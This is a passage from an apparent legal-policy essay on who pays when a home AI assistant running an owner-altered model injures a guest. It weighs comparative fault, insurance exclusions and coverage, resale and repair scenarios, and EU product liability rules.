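The jury's percentages roughly follow the principle in Buytaert's essay *Responsibility follows control* that people should answer for the choices they controlled. Buytaert compares AI with drunk driving. The driver is responsible, but in many US states a bar that serves a visibly intoxicated person can also be liable for the harm that follows. By that reasoning, a host that knows a model is dangerous and keeps offering it should share the responsibility.

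This is the fairest of the three approaches for deciding who was at fault, but it doesn't ensure that the victim gets paid. The owner and publisher have 70 percent of the fault in this case and can pay only 10 percent of the damages. *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, 2026) includes such fragmentation of liability among the characteristic risks of letting outsiders fine-tune general-purpose models. If responsibility follows control, joint liability or insurance has to make up the difference.

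### Whether insurance covers altered products

The guest's best source of compensation may be the owner's home insurance. US policies commonly include at least $100,000 of liability cover, and many owners buy more. These policies usually exclude injuries that the policyholder expected or intended. The owner changed the model on purpose but didn't expect anyone to get hurt, so he has a good argument that he is covered. A publisher who makes money from altered models could be denied cover under another common exclusion, for business activities.

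If the owner had $500,000 of insurance, he could pay his whole share. The guest would then receive $800,000, twice as much as before, even in a state where each defendant pays only its own share.

People with few assets have little reason to buy large liability policies. If an owner with only $100,000 to lose buys a $1,000,000 policy, he spends nine-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have to bear. A legislature could make insurance compulsory, as most US states do for drivers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can shut out people with little money. They also tend to improve safety only when insurers can see how careful their customers are. Insurers can't easily tell which model a customer runs at home, though they can check a driver's accident record.

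The host and the device maker would rely on commercial insurance, which is becoming less certain to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. A company whose insurer adopts one might have to pay the guest from its own funds. A large device maker could manage that, but an order to pay $900,000 could bankrupt a small host.

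The guest's health insurance would probably pay many of her medical bills first. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that this is a reason not to hold AI companies strictly liable. Customers already pay for health insurance, and they would pay again through higher prices if AI companies had to insure the same injuries. The extra cost is worthwhile only if strict liability improves safety enough. This is a serious objection to a rule covering every AI injury, but it is weaker for losses that health insurance doesn't cover, such as the guest's pain or lost wages.

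### Changing the facts

If the owner sells the assistant without mentioning the altered model and it injures a guest in the buyer's home, most of the blame moves to the seller, because the buyer wasn't careless. A private seller would still face only a negligence claim. Someone who alters and resells assistants as a business could face strict product liability, and couldn't use the modification defence because the device was already altered when it was sold.

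If a repairer installed the altered model without telling the owner, the repairer would bear most of the fault that would otherwise be the owner's. That could help the guest, because a repair business is easy to find and more likely to have insurance. If the owner asked for the change, the owner and the repairer would share the blame.

The result is very different if a part that nobody altered causes the injury. If the original battery is defective and catches fire, the altered model is irrelevant and the maker may owe the full $1,000,000. The maker might still argue that the model overworked the processor and overheated the battery. Experts would then have to determine whether the battery would have failed anyway.

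If the owner is injured, his 50 percent share of the fault reduces the award to $500,000. Where each defendant pays only its own share, he could collect $300,000 from the host and the maker together. In some states he would recover nothing because he bears half the fault. Alabama, where the guest could collect the full award, generally bars a negligence claim by anyone whose own carelessness contributed to the injury.

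Under the European Union's new product liability directive, the device maker would owe the guest the full amount, or perhaps nothing if the owner's change caused the defect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) puts product liability on those who deploy modified models, but the directive spares private users like this owner. The guest might then have only a negligence claim against him and receive his $100,000. She would have a better chance of recovering more in Germany, where most households have private liability insurance, often with limits of several million euros.
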